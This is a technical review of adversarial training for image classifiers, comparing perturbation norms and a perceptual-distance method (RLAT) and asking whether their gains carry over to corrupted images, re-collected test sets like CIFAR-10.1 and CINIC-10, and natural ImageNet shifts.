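L2 training has no clear advantage at equal perturbation length. At 1/255, the single-step L-infinity attack moves almost every colour value by the full radius, so its perturbations have an L2 length of about 0.22. L2 training with a radius of 0.2 scored 82.9%, almost the same as the 82.7% for L-infinity. At larger sizes L2 training may even do worse, because an L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains every perturbation allowed by the 8/255 limit and many others. Its accuracy had already fallen to 73.7% at a radius of 1, about the same as L-infinity training at 8/255.

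### Changes concentrated in a few pixels

An L2 attacker can also concentrate its changes in a few pixels. At the benchmark radii, it can change a single colour value by half its range, whereas an L-infinity attacker can change each value by at most about 3%. L2 training should therefore help more with impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically and leaves the rest unchanged.

The sweeps of Sridhar and colleagues for L-infinity and Kireev and colleagues for L2 agree with this. Both used a ResNet-18, and the table gives the best accuracy each reached on each kind of noise:

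| Noise | L-infinity training | L2 training | L2 lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 84.6% at 3/255 | 85.1% at 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shot | 86.1% at 2/255 | 87.0% at 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Impulse | 76.1% at 3/255 | 79.7% at 0.5 | 3.6 |

L2-trained models lead L-infinity-trained ones by 2.8 points on Gaussian noise, 2.1 on shot noise and 6.3 on impulse noise at the radii that gave the best overall averages (0.1 for L2 and 1/255 for L-infinity). Averaged over 15 corruptions, these three leads alone contribute 0.7 points, as much as the whole lead in the controlled comparison. But the two groups trained their networks differently, so the match may be partly coincidence.

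Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, also tested the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values and so allows large changes to a few of them. They compared three WideResNet-28-10 networks trained at the usual CIFAR-10 radii (12 for L1). Accuracy on corrupted images was 78.2% with L1 training, 77.2% with L2 and 73.4% with L-infinity. Under an attack limited only in how many pixels it could change, the order was the same but the differences were much larger, with accuracies of 79.0%, 67.5% and 55.5%.

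The L1 result suggests that the shape of the perturbation limit matters as well as its size. An L1 attacker with a radius of 12 can switch twelve colour values from zero to full brightness, a change of L2 length 3.5. That is twice as long as the longest L-infinity change, yet the L1 network was the most accurate on corrupted images. This evidence is weaker than the controlled comparison because it comes from only one network per norm, with untuned radii.

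*Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) trained networks on random perturbations of different norms and averaged the results over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. L-infinity noise again compared poorly, giving the smallest gain in robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost. L0 noise, which changes a limited number of values by any amount, reduced clean accuracy the least, but its benefits carried over less well to noise of other norms.

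### Transfer between types of attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared the norms at more similar perturbation sizes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, changes to the coefficients used in JPEG compression, and elastic deformation, which shifts pixels by small, smoothly varying distances. They used six or seven radii for each type and tested every network against all 32 resulting attacks.

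They matched L2 radii of 300 to 4,800 with L-infinity radii of 1 to 16, on the scale from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so changing every value by 1 gives an L2 length of 388. Each L2 radius was therefore about 77% of the largest L2 length that its L-infinity counterpart allows. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the figure is 29%.

The L2 networks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks and more accurate against all the other types. This held at every radius where L-infinity training was useful, so the result does not depend on exactly how the radii are paired. It is some of the best evidence that the norm itself matters, but Kang and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, not ordinary corruptions.

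At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, Jiang and Singh's results are more mixed. Their L2 network did better against worst-case versions of fog and JPEG compression, while the L-infinity network did better against worst-case snow, elastic deformation and Gabor noise (random striped patterns). The L-infinity network had trained on perturbations up to three and a half times as large in L2 norm, which may have helped it against strong attacks.

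Training against one type of attack can also reduce resistance to others. When Kang and colleagues trained models against elastic deformations of size 4 or more, accuracy generally rose against deformations that strong but fell against every other type of attack. To show that a poor choice of radii can mislead, they also deliberately mismatched the ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results.

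To avoid this, they recommend testing each type over a range of radii. Training at the smallest radius should leave accuracy close to that of ordinary training. The largest radius should either reduce accuracy substantially or alter the images enough to confuse people. A comparison of published CIFAR-10 models at 0.5 and 8/255 covers only one radius in each range.

### Training on several norms at once

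If each norm protects against different changes, training on several might seem better than choosing one. Jiang and Singh describe three ways to do this with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks:

- Worst-case training attacks each image under every norm and trains on the version with the highest loss.
- Average training uses the mean of the losses under the different norms.
- Random sampling picks one norm at a time, which costs about as much as training on a single norm.

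Their own method, RAMP, builds on worst-case training with the L1 and L-infinity norms. It penalizes a network for making different predictions on the two attacked versions of an image, but only for images that the network still classifies correctly under the first attack. RAMP also runs an epoch of ordinary training alongside each epoch of adversarial training. For each layer, it compares the two weight changes and mixes in the ordinary one only if they point in broadly similar directions.

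None of the multi-norm methods they tested on CIFAR-10 corruptions beat training on L1 or L2 alone:

| Training | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 78.2% | 12.8% |
| L2 | 77.2% | 16.2% |
| L-infinity | 73.4% | 19.1% |
| Random sampling of L1 and L-infinity | 71.5% | 21.9% |
| Worst case of all three norms | 71.0% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 75.5% | 26.1% |

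Training on several norms improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which is its main purpose. Its lower accuracy on corrupted images probably reflects the usual loss of standard accuracy, since resisting several norms is harder than resisting one. On a smaller ResNet-18, worst-case training reached 80.4% accuracy on clean images, compared with 84.2% for L-infinity training alone.

Smaller radii might help here too. When Jiang and Singh reduced the L-infinity radius from 8/255 to 2/255 and left the other two radii unchanged, RAMP's standard accuracy on the ResNet-18 rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. No one seems to have tested multi-norm training with radii tuned for corruption accuracy.

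### A perceptual distance

Kireev and colleagues took the small L2 lead as a sign that the choice of distance matters, and tried one designed to match human judgements. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the activity they produce inside a neural network:

d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖₂²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x, and αₗ is the weight given to that layer. The original LPIPS uses a network already trained on ImageNet, and the layer weights were fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike.

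LPIPS reflects the harm done by some corruptions much better than L2 distance does. At the highest severity, brightening changes a CIFAR-10 image more than fog does by L2 distance (13.0 against 10.2), although fog lowers accuracy far more. By LPIPS, fog changes the image two and a half times as much as brightening does (0.33 against 0.13). Across severity levels, LPIPS tracked an ordinary network's error rate more closely than L2 distance did for every group of corruptions except noise.

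L2 training may already provide some perceptual robustness. Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models against two attacks limited by LPIPS. Among L2-trained models, robust accuracy against the familiar L2 attack predicted accuracy under these attacks moderately well, with R² values of 0.51 and 0.40. Among L-infinity-trained models, the corresponding values were 0.29 and 0.02. These values measure how closely the two kinds of robustness are correlated, not which models are more robust.

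### Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training

Adversarial training with LPIPS takes a lot of computation because a neural network defines the distance. After each attack step, PGD has to bring the image back within the distance limit, and no simple formula does this for LPIPS. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem with relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), which perturbs the network's internal layers directly.

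Suppose that LPIPS uses only one layer, and that it belongs to the classifier being trained. The classifier can then be written as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is the part up to that layer and h is the rest. The attacker's problem is

max over δ of L(h(φ(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

Let v = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) be the change at the chosen layer. The same problem is then

max over δ and v of L(h(φ(x) + v), y), subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε and v = φ(x + δ) − φ(x)

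The last condition requires that some altered image actually produces the change v. RLAT drops this condition, which leaves

max over v of L(h(φ(x) + v), y), subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε

This is an ordinary L2 attack on a layer instead of an image, so the limit is easy to enforce. The relaxed attacker can make every change the original could, plus changes that no image could cause, so the highest loss it can reach is at least as high as the original attacker's.

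With several layers, RLAT adds a separate perturbation to each one. It also replaces the shared LPIPS limit with a limit for each layer, which again only gives the attacker more freedom. The original weights αₗ no longer apply because the network that defines the distance keeps changing during training, so Kireev and colleagues made each limit proportional to the size of the layer's output and inversely proportional to the layer's depth.

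RLAT perturbs the input image, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the later blocks. It computes the loss gradient at each of these places, takes one full-length step along each gradient, and updates the network on the result. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RLAT took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for L2 or L-infinity adversarial training and 9.4 hours for Fast PAT, an earlier method that searches for real images within an LPIPS limit.

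RLAT made the network more resistant to LPIPS-limited attacks than either L2 training or Fast PAT, even though its perturbations need not correspond to any image. Its accuracy on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C was 84.1%, compared with 83.4% for L2 training. Fast PAT scored lower than RLAT both in the main comparison (80.6%) and in a breakdown by severity (82.4%). RLAT's lead over L2 training was 0.4 points with a WideResNet-28-10 and also 0.4 points on ImageNet-100.

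Combined with AugMix and its consistency loss, RLAT reached 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for training with either norm. On ImageNet-100, RLAT added 0.6 points both to training on images with altered artistic styles and to training on noise from a second network trained to cause errors.

The gain over L2 training comes entirely from four of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on impulse noise, 3.2 on glass blur, 2.6 on Gaussian noise and 2.4 on shot noise. It changed by less than a point on each of the other eleven, with slight drops on fog and contrast.

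This is unexpected if the argument for LPIPS is right, because noise is the only group of corruptions for which LPIPS tracked errors less well than L2 distance. The benefit may come simply from training on a wider variety of perturbations. Raising the L2 radius from 0.1 to 0.2 also improved accuracy on all three kinds of noise and on glass blur, but reduced accuracy on fog by six points. RLAT achieved similar gains while losing less than one point on fog.

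## Does the advantage extend to re-collected test sets and images from another source?

The advantage probably does not extend to these images. Among robust models, those with higher robust accuracy tend to be more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, but they usually have higher standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 too. In the limited evidence on individual models, adversarially trained networks fall on or slightly below the trend that relates other models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the new images. Because adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, a network on this trend labels fewer of the new images correctly than an ordinary one.

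### Ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10.1

All 30 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, from 4 points for the best to 15 for one of the weakest. On the linear trend described earlier, a classifier that scores one point higher on the original test set scores about 1.6 points higher on the new one. The ranking hardly changed, with no classifier moving more than four places. The same team's follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), again found large drops and almost the same ranking.

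Six of the 30 show how closely individual classifiers follow the line:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Predicted by the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 91.8% | +1.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.8% | −0.1 |
| DenseNet | 95.5% | 87.6% | 89.2% | −1.6 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 86.0% | −0.8 |
| AlexNet, with data augmentation | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.9% | −0.4 |
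| AlexNet, without augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% | 67.3% | +1.6 |

None of the 30 is more than 1.6 points from the line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, repeated the comparison with 1,060 classifiers, some of which used methods much older than neural networks. They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%. A straight line accounted for 99.5% of the variation.

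### The cause of the drop

The newest models gained most on the new images, whereas they should have gained least if years of tuning on the same 10,000 test images had inflated the old scores. Recht and colleagues also retrained three networks on reshuffled CIFAR-10 images, holding out a fifth of the old training set for testing. The scores were close to those on the original test set (93.5% to 94.0% for one network that had scored 93.0%), so the original test set is not unusually easy compared with the rest of CIFAR-10.

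Other explanations account for little of the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the original test images are near-duplicates of training images, which explains at most one percentage point. Retuning one network raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that a small, unintended distribution shift remained despite their care, but they could not identify it. Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to only 85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts. They took this as evidence against a large shift, but the test is weak because they added just 1,010 images to 50,000.

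Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 may do worse on re-collected images because the new images are harder, or because training fits the classifiers to patterns peculiar to that dataset. To test this, Miller and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, and restricted their answers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The accuracy of these networks still fell on the re-collected images, but by less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, although people do about equally well on the old and new images. Adversarial training could plausibly help with the dataset-specific patterns if small perturbations can destroy them.

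### Ordinary classifiers on CINIC-10

Darlow and colleagues apparently trained their networks on CINIC-10 itself, so the accuracies they published with it do not measure a shift. The accuracies do limit how much of the error could come from noisy images or doubtful labels. A ResNet-18 mislabelled 9.7% of the test split. Even if all those errors were on the ImageNet images, its error rate on those images would be about 12.5%, which is the most that bad images and labels could explain.

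Miller and colleagues tested 949 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on the 70,000 ImageNet images alone. A straight line on the probit scale accounted for 99.1% of the variation in accuracy, nearly as much as on CIFAR-10.1. Changing network size, regularisation, training time or the amount of training data moved classifiers along the line but not away from it.

### RobustBench's plot

In 2021, Croce and colleagues measured the standard accuracy of the RobustBench models on both sets, and plotted the results separately for models trained for L-infinity robustness, L2 robustness and corruptions. Models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 tended to be more accurate on both sets. But they reported only for CIFAR-10-C that robust models tended to be significantly more accurate than the ordinary network.

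They also noted that higher robust accuracy often comes with higher standard accuracy. For example, a small L-infinity model from 2020 has 83.3% standard and 43.2% robust accuracy, while a much larger one from 2021, trained with extra data, has 92.2% and 66.6%. From standard accuracy alone, the line for ordinary classifiers predicts that they will score 69.4% and 83.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Accuracy on the new images would therefore rise by more than 14 points even if robustness contributed nothing. The same line predicts about 88% for RobustBench's ordinary network, which is higher than both even though its robust accuracy is zero.

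Many of the best robust models were trained on additional pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10.1 also comes from. Those pictures may improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Sampling error

CIFAR-10.1 is too small to reveal modest differences. If a classifier labels a share p of n images correctly, the 95% interval extends on either side by about

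1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ) = 1.96 × √( 0.85 × 0.15/2000 ) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 85%. If two such classifiers had separate test sets of this size, the difference between them would be uncertain by 2.2 points. Testing both on the same images helps, because only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If those make up 10% of the set, the uncertainty is 1.4 points, so a lead of one point could still be chance.

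Effective robustness is less certain than accuracy because it also depends on the score on the original test set, and the slope of 1.62 magnifies the error in that score. The hypothetical classifier in the first section has an effective robustness of +2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 points either way, not counting uncertainty in the line itself. CINIC-10 has 70,000 images, so an accuracy of 75% on it is uncertain by only 0.3 points.

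### Individual robust models

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the 2023 results of Li and colleagues. For each model they give one combined accuracy, the mean of its corruption accuracy and its average accuracy on four other test sets. The four are CIFAR-10.1, the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, a second re-collected set called CIFAR-10.2, and a set of artistic renditions. RobustBench lists the corruption accuracy of some of the same models, so the average over the four sets is twice the combined figure minus the corruption accuracy:

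| Model | Standard accuracy | Combined accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Average on the four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained for corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 92.8% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix and RLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 71.0% |
| L-infinity WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 92.2% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 66.8% |
| L-infinity WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 91.1% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 64.6% |

A straight line through the first two models predicts 66.5% and 64.6% for the two L-infinity models, almost exactly what they scored. On the probit scale, the predictions are 67.6% and 66.3%, which would put the L-infinity models 0.8 and 1.7 points below the trend. Neither L-infinity model is clearly above the trend on either scale.

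This evidence is weak. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, and neither is an ordinary network, because RLAT itself uses small adversarial perturbations. Both L-infinity models had extra training data, which if anything should have helped them. The average could also hide a gain on one set and a loss on another.

Li and colleagues also calculated effective robustness for several training methods and got −1.1 points for a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training. But half of that result comes from corruptions, and the baseline appears to be other robust models. They found close linear trends among robust models for most shifts, but those trends could lie above or below the one for ordinary networks.

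If adversarially trained models lie on the ordinary trend, the gap between their accuracy and that of ordinary models widens under shift. With a slope of 1.62, the gaps of 7.9 points (L-infinity) and 4.0 points (L2) that Bunzel found on clean images would grow to about 13 and 6.5 points on CIFAR-10.1. An L-infinity model would need an effective robustness of +13 points to match its ordinary counterpart. Even the ten most robust L-infinity models on the leaderboard average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model on clean images.

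Smaller radii would cost less. The 1.8 points that Kireev and colleagues' network lost at 1/255 correspond to about 3 points on CIFAR-10.1.

### What insensitivity to small changes could repair

Adversarial training can help with a corrupted image by moving the decision boundary away from its clean original. A re-collected photograph has no such original. It may show a different cat in a different pose, which no small perturbation of a training image could produce. There is no obvious disturbance to the colours either. Darlow and colleagues found that colour intensities were distributed very similarly in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet parts of CINIC-10.

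A simple model from Miller and colleagues suggests why the training method might hardly matter. Suppose that two classes have means μ and −μ and vary randomly around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift change μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and change σ to cσ. The accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

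Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (a/c) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (b/cσ) θ·Δ

In n dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√n, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier trained without knowledge of Δ, including an adversarially trained one, then lies close to the same line on the probit scale.

In the model, the common line disappears if the data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. Penalising large weights during training then improves accuracy under the shift. Miller and colleagues found a similar contrast on real images. A line accounted for only 44% of the variation when they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, but for 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Among classifiers with the same standard accuracy, the training method can therefore make a much larger difference under Gaussian noise than on CIFAR-10.1.

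Still, an adversarially trained classifier may not follow a trend that ordinary classifiers follow closely. Fog has a trend almost as close as CIFAR-10.1's (R² = 0.990), yet the best L2 network of Kireev and colleagues lost 11 points on fog and only 1.5 on clean images. A trend would need a slope of about seven to predict that. On CIFAR-10.1, however, Miller and colleagues knew of no useful model that departed substantially from the trend, and they cite earlier studies in which adversarial training brought no gain on other natural shifts.

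### Features that small perturbations can reverse

The best argument for expecting a benefit concerns the features a classifier learns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if it still points to the correct class after the worst permitted perturbation:

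E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. Adversarial training suppresses such features. If they depend on accidents of how CIFAR-10's creators collected its images, an adversarially trained network should lose less accuracy on new images than a standard one.

Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features pointed to the correct label. They took a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and perturbed it by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network classified it as another class, such as cat. They then labeled the image "cat", though a person would still see a dog. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

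They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the networks scored 63.3% with random classes and 43.7% with the fixed rule. On CIFAR-10.1, they scored 55% and 44%. Features that a tiny perturbation can reverse therefore remained useful on re-collected images, which counts against these features causing most of the drop in accuracy.

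Ilyas and colleagues point out that both networks did better than the linear trend predicts, but that comparison means little because Recht and colleagues fitted the line to classifiers scoring between 82% and 97%. Extending it to these networks gives predictions of 37% and 5%, and 5% is below the 10% that random guessing would achieve. A probit line fitted to the same 30 classifiers gives more sensible predictions of about 47% and 29%, though both networks still scored well above them.

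Even so, the two networks may have no special resistance to the shift. Miller and colleagues note that a classifier can rise above the probit trend by guessing at random on some images. If an ordinary network with 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the expected 88.9% on CIFAR-10.1 guessed often enough to lower its CIFAR-10 score to 63.3% or 43.7%, it would score about 59% or 41% on CIFAR-10.1. One of the measured scores is 4 points below its estimate and the other is 3 points above, so the experiment does not consistently show that non-robust features carry over better or worse than others.

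The result may not extend to CINIC-10. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 could both retain fine detail peculiar to Tiny Images. For CINIC-10, Darlow and colleagues shrank larger ImageNet pictures themselves, which may have left different fine detail. If non-robust features depend on such detail, adversarial training is more likely to help on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10.1. However, Ilyas and colleagues reported this test only for CIFAR-10.1.

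## Do the findings hold on ImageNet and under other natural shifts?

The findings mostly hold. On re-collected ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained classifiers stay close to the trend for ordinary networks, as they seem to on CIFAR-10. Most of them have much lower standard accuracy, so they label fewer of the new images correctly. They do better than the trend on neighbouring video frames and on paintings and other renditions, but they are often no more accurate than ordinary networks. Adversarial training may do harm when a shift changes the background behind an object.

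### The ImageNet testbed

Taori and colleagues developed the measures of effective and relative robustness for a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They used the 78 ordinary networks to set the trend for each shift. Another 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and most of the rest were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

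A shift counted as natural if its images were unmodified. The natural test sets were:

- ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's own collection procedure, as CIFAR-10.1 does for CIFAR-10;
- ObjectNet, photographs of household objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet;
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, two sets of video frames;
- ImageNet-A, web photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

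Each video set provides two tests. The first uses a single "anchor" frame from each video. The second adds up to 20 similar frames close to each anchor, and a network fails on a video if it mislabels the anchor or any of the added frames.

Standard accuracy explained nearly all the variation among ordinary networks on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

### Re-collected photographs

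The effective robustness of adversarially trained networks on ImageNetV2 was close to zero:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.4% | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.9% | +1.4 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 62.3% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial, with denoising layers | 65.3% | +0.4 |
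| ResNeXt-101, adversarial, with denoising layers | 68.3% | −0.1 |

The effective robustness of ordinary networks ranges from about −0.9 to +1.0 points, so only the network trained at 8/255 stands out, but few ordinary networks are inaccurate enough to compare with it. The network trained at 4/255 starts 14 points behind the ordinary ResNet-50, and half a point of effective robustness makes little difference to that gap.

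AdvProp, which trains on clean images and adversarial ones of small radius, did slightly better. The testbed includes EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment, with and without AdvProp. In the five pairs from B3 to B7, AdvProp raised standard accuracy by up to 0.8 points and effective robustness by 0.1 to 0.6 points, so accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose too. For the smaller B1 and B2, both measures fell slightly. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but together they suggest that training with small radii does little harm to accuracy on re-collected photographs and may help a little.

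### Video frames

Adversarial training had a larger effect on video. When networks were scored on the worst frame near each anchor frame, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Of the natural shifts, this one is most like an attack, because the nearby frames are slightly altered versions of the anchor and a network fails if it gets any of them wrong.

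Relative robustness was still negative. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points less accurate on YTBB-Robust. Their predictions changed less from frame to frame, but they made more mistakes on the anchor frames.

### Do gains on synthetic corruptions predict gains on natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues also calculated effective robustness on corrupted images and under PGD attacks, and correlated both with effective robustness on each natural shift. They left the ordinary networks that define the trends out of these correlations.

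| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

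Networks that resist attacks tend to be more consistent between video frames, but their resistance barely predicts how well they do on re-collected photographs. Consistency between frames has a correlation of about −0.6 with robustness to fog and low contrast. Adversarially trained networks probably cause much of this negative correlation, since they do well on neighbouring frames and badly on fog.

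Training on a corruption may not help with natural shifts, even when robustness to the two is positively correlated. Networks with high effective robustness to brightness changes or blur tended to do somewhat better on re-collected images, but networks trained on brightened or blurred images gained little on them. Taori and colleagues concluded that synthetic tests are at most weak predictors of robustness to natural shifts.

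### Real blur and artistic renditions

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed this conclusion. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to compare with the synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table converts their error rates for ResNet-50s into accuracies:

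| Training | Original images, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blurs | Real blurry images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% | 35% | 41.3% |
| L-infinity adversarial, 4/255 | 74.9% | 31.4% | 26% | 28.4% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 46% | 45.6% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 45% | 45.8% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 92.0% | 46.8% | 55% | 48.3% |

Synthetic gains clearly carried over to natural images in two cases. Networks that handled synthetic blur better also handled real blur better, and data augmentation improved accuracy on renditions without lowering it much on the original images. But adversarial training lowered accuracy in every column.

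That network was a poor representative of adversarial training. It labelled only 53.8% of the full ImageNet test set correctly, while the adversarially trained network in the earlier testbed reached 62.4% at the same radius. Even so, the weaker network was 17 points behind the ordinary network on the original images and only 5 points behind on renditions.

Adversarially trained networks can be more accurate than ordinary ones on ImageNet-R. When Taori and colleagues added it to their analysis, one network with denoising layers and PGD training had an effective robustness of +22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. An AdvProp network was the most accurate among networks without extra training data, at 57.8%. These results fit the view that adversarial training makes networks rely more on coarse structure, since a drawing of a dog keeps its shape but loses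 the texture of its fur.

Adversarial training with the small radii that suit corruptions has little effect on accuracy on renditions. Kireev and colleagues tested their ImageNet-100 networks on the matching classes of ImageNet-R, and the ordinary, L-infinity and L2 networks all scored 33.2%. On ImageNet-A, the ordinary network scored 5.9%, the L-infinity network 5.0% and the L2 network 5.5%. Kireev and colleagues chose the radii for accuracy on corruptions, so other radii might do better on these two datasets.

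AugMix alone lowered accuracy on renditions to 31.5% in this study but raised it by five points in the larger study. Training on images with altered artistic styles raised accuracy to 35.1%, and adding RLAT raised it to 37.0%.

Gains on synthetic corruptions seem to carry over to natural shifts that alter the same things, such as sharpness or texture, but they did not carry over when the content changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from North American storefronts and tested them on French ones. The ordinary network's error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best augmentation lowered it only to 55.4%. The researchers did not test adversarial training on this shift.

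### How adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

One reason to hope that adversarial training would help with new photographs is that it suppresses features that small perturbations can reverse. But some misleading features are hard to reverse. Ducks often appear on water, for instance, and an attacker limited to perturbations of 8/255 cannot turn a lake into a meadow. An adversarially trained network might therefore learn to rely more on the lake to recognize a duck.

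Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked this out for linear regression. The input x contains core features, which determine the output y, and spurious features, which are merely correlated with the core ones. A predictor with weights θ outputs the weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩. If an attacker can change x by at most ε in the L-p norm, the worst squared error is

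( |y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q )², with 1/p + 1/q = 1

because ε‖θ‖_q is the most the attacker can move the output. For normally distributed data, the average of this expression is

σ² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖_q · σ + ε²‖θ‖_q²

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error. Ordinary training minimises σ² alone, which is lowest when the spurious features have no weight. Adversarial training also favours a small ‖θ‖_q and accepts some extra error to get it.

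Suppose that a spurious feature nearly copies a core one. The predictor can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each of the two a weight of ½, and its output will be almost the same. The penalty depends on the attacker's norm:

| Attacker's norm | Penalty on the weights, ‖θ‖_q | All weight on the core feature | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
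| L-infinity | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Splitting a model's weight across more features helps against L1 and L2 attackers, who must divide a fixed budget among those features, but not against an L-infinity attacker, who can change every feature by the full radius at once.

The L-infinity result changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of only ⅓ gives the same output, and the penalty falls from 1 to ⅓. L-infinity training then favours the spurious feature too.

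Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two core and three spurious features. With L1 and L2 training, a larger radius put more of the squared weight on the spurious features. L-infinity training put no weight on them until the researchers increased the scale of those features. When the researchers disturbed the correlations at test time, performance fell more for predictors that used all five features than for predictors restricted to the core ones.

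The model treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two can overlap in a photograph. The proof shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features in a simple setting, but a deep network may behave differently.

### Experiments with changed backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 real networks, which were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet at five radii for each norm. The L2 radii ran from 0.25 to 5 and the L-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The L2 and L-infinity networks had similar standard accuracy at each pair of corresponding radii, so differences between the norms are unlikely to come from accuracy alone.

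ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes the objects onto backgrounds from other images, either of the same class or chosen at random. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed from same-class to random. The ResNet-50 with an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

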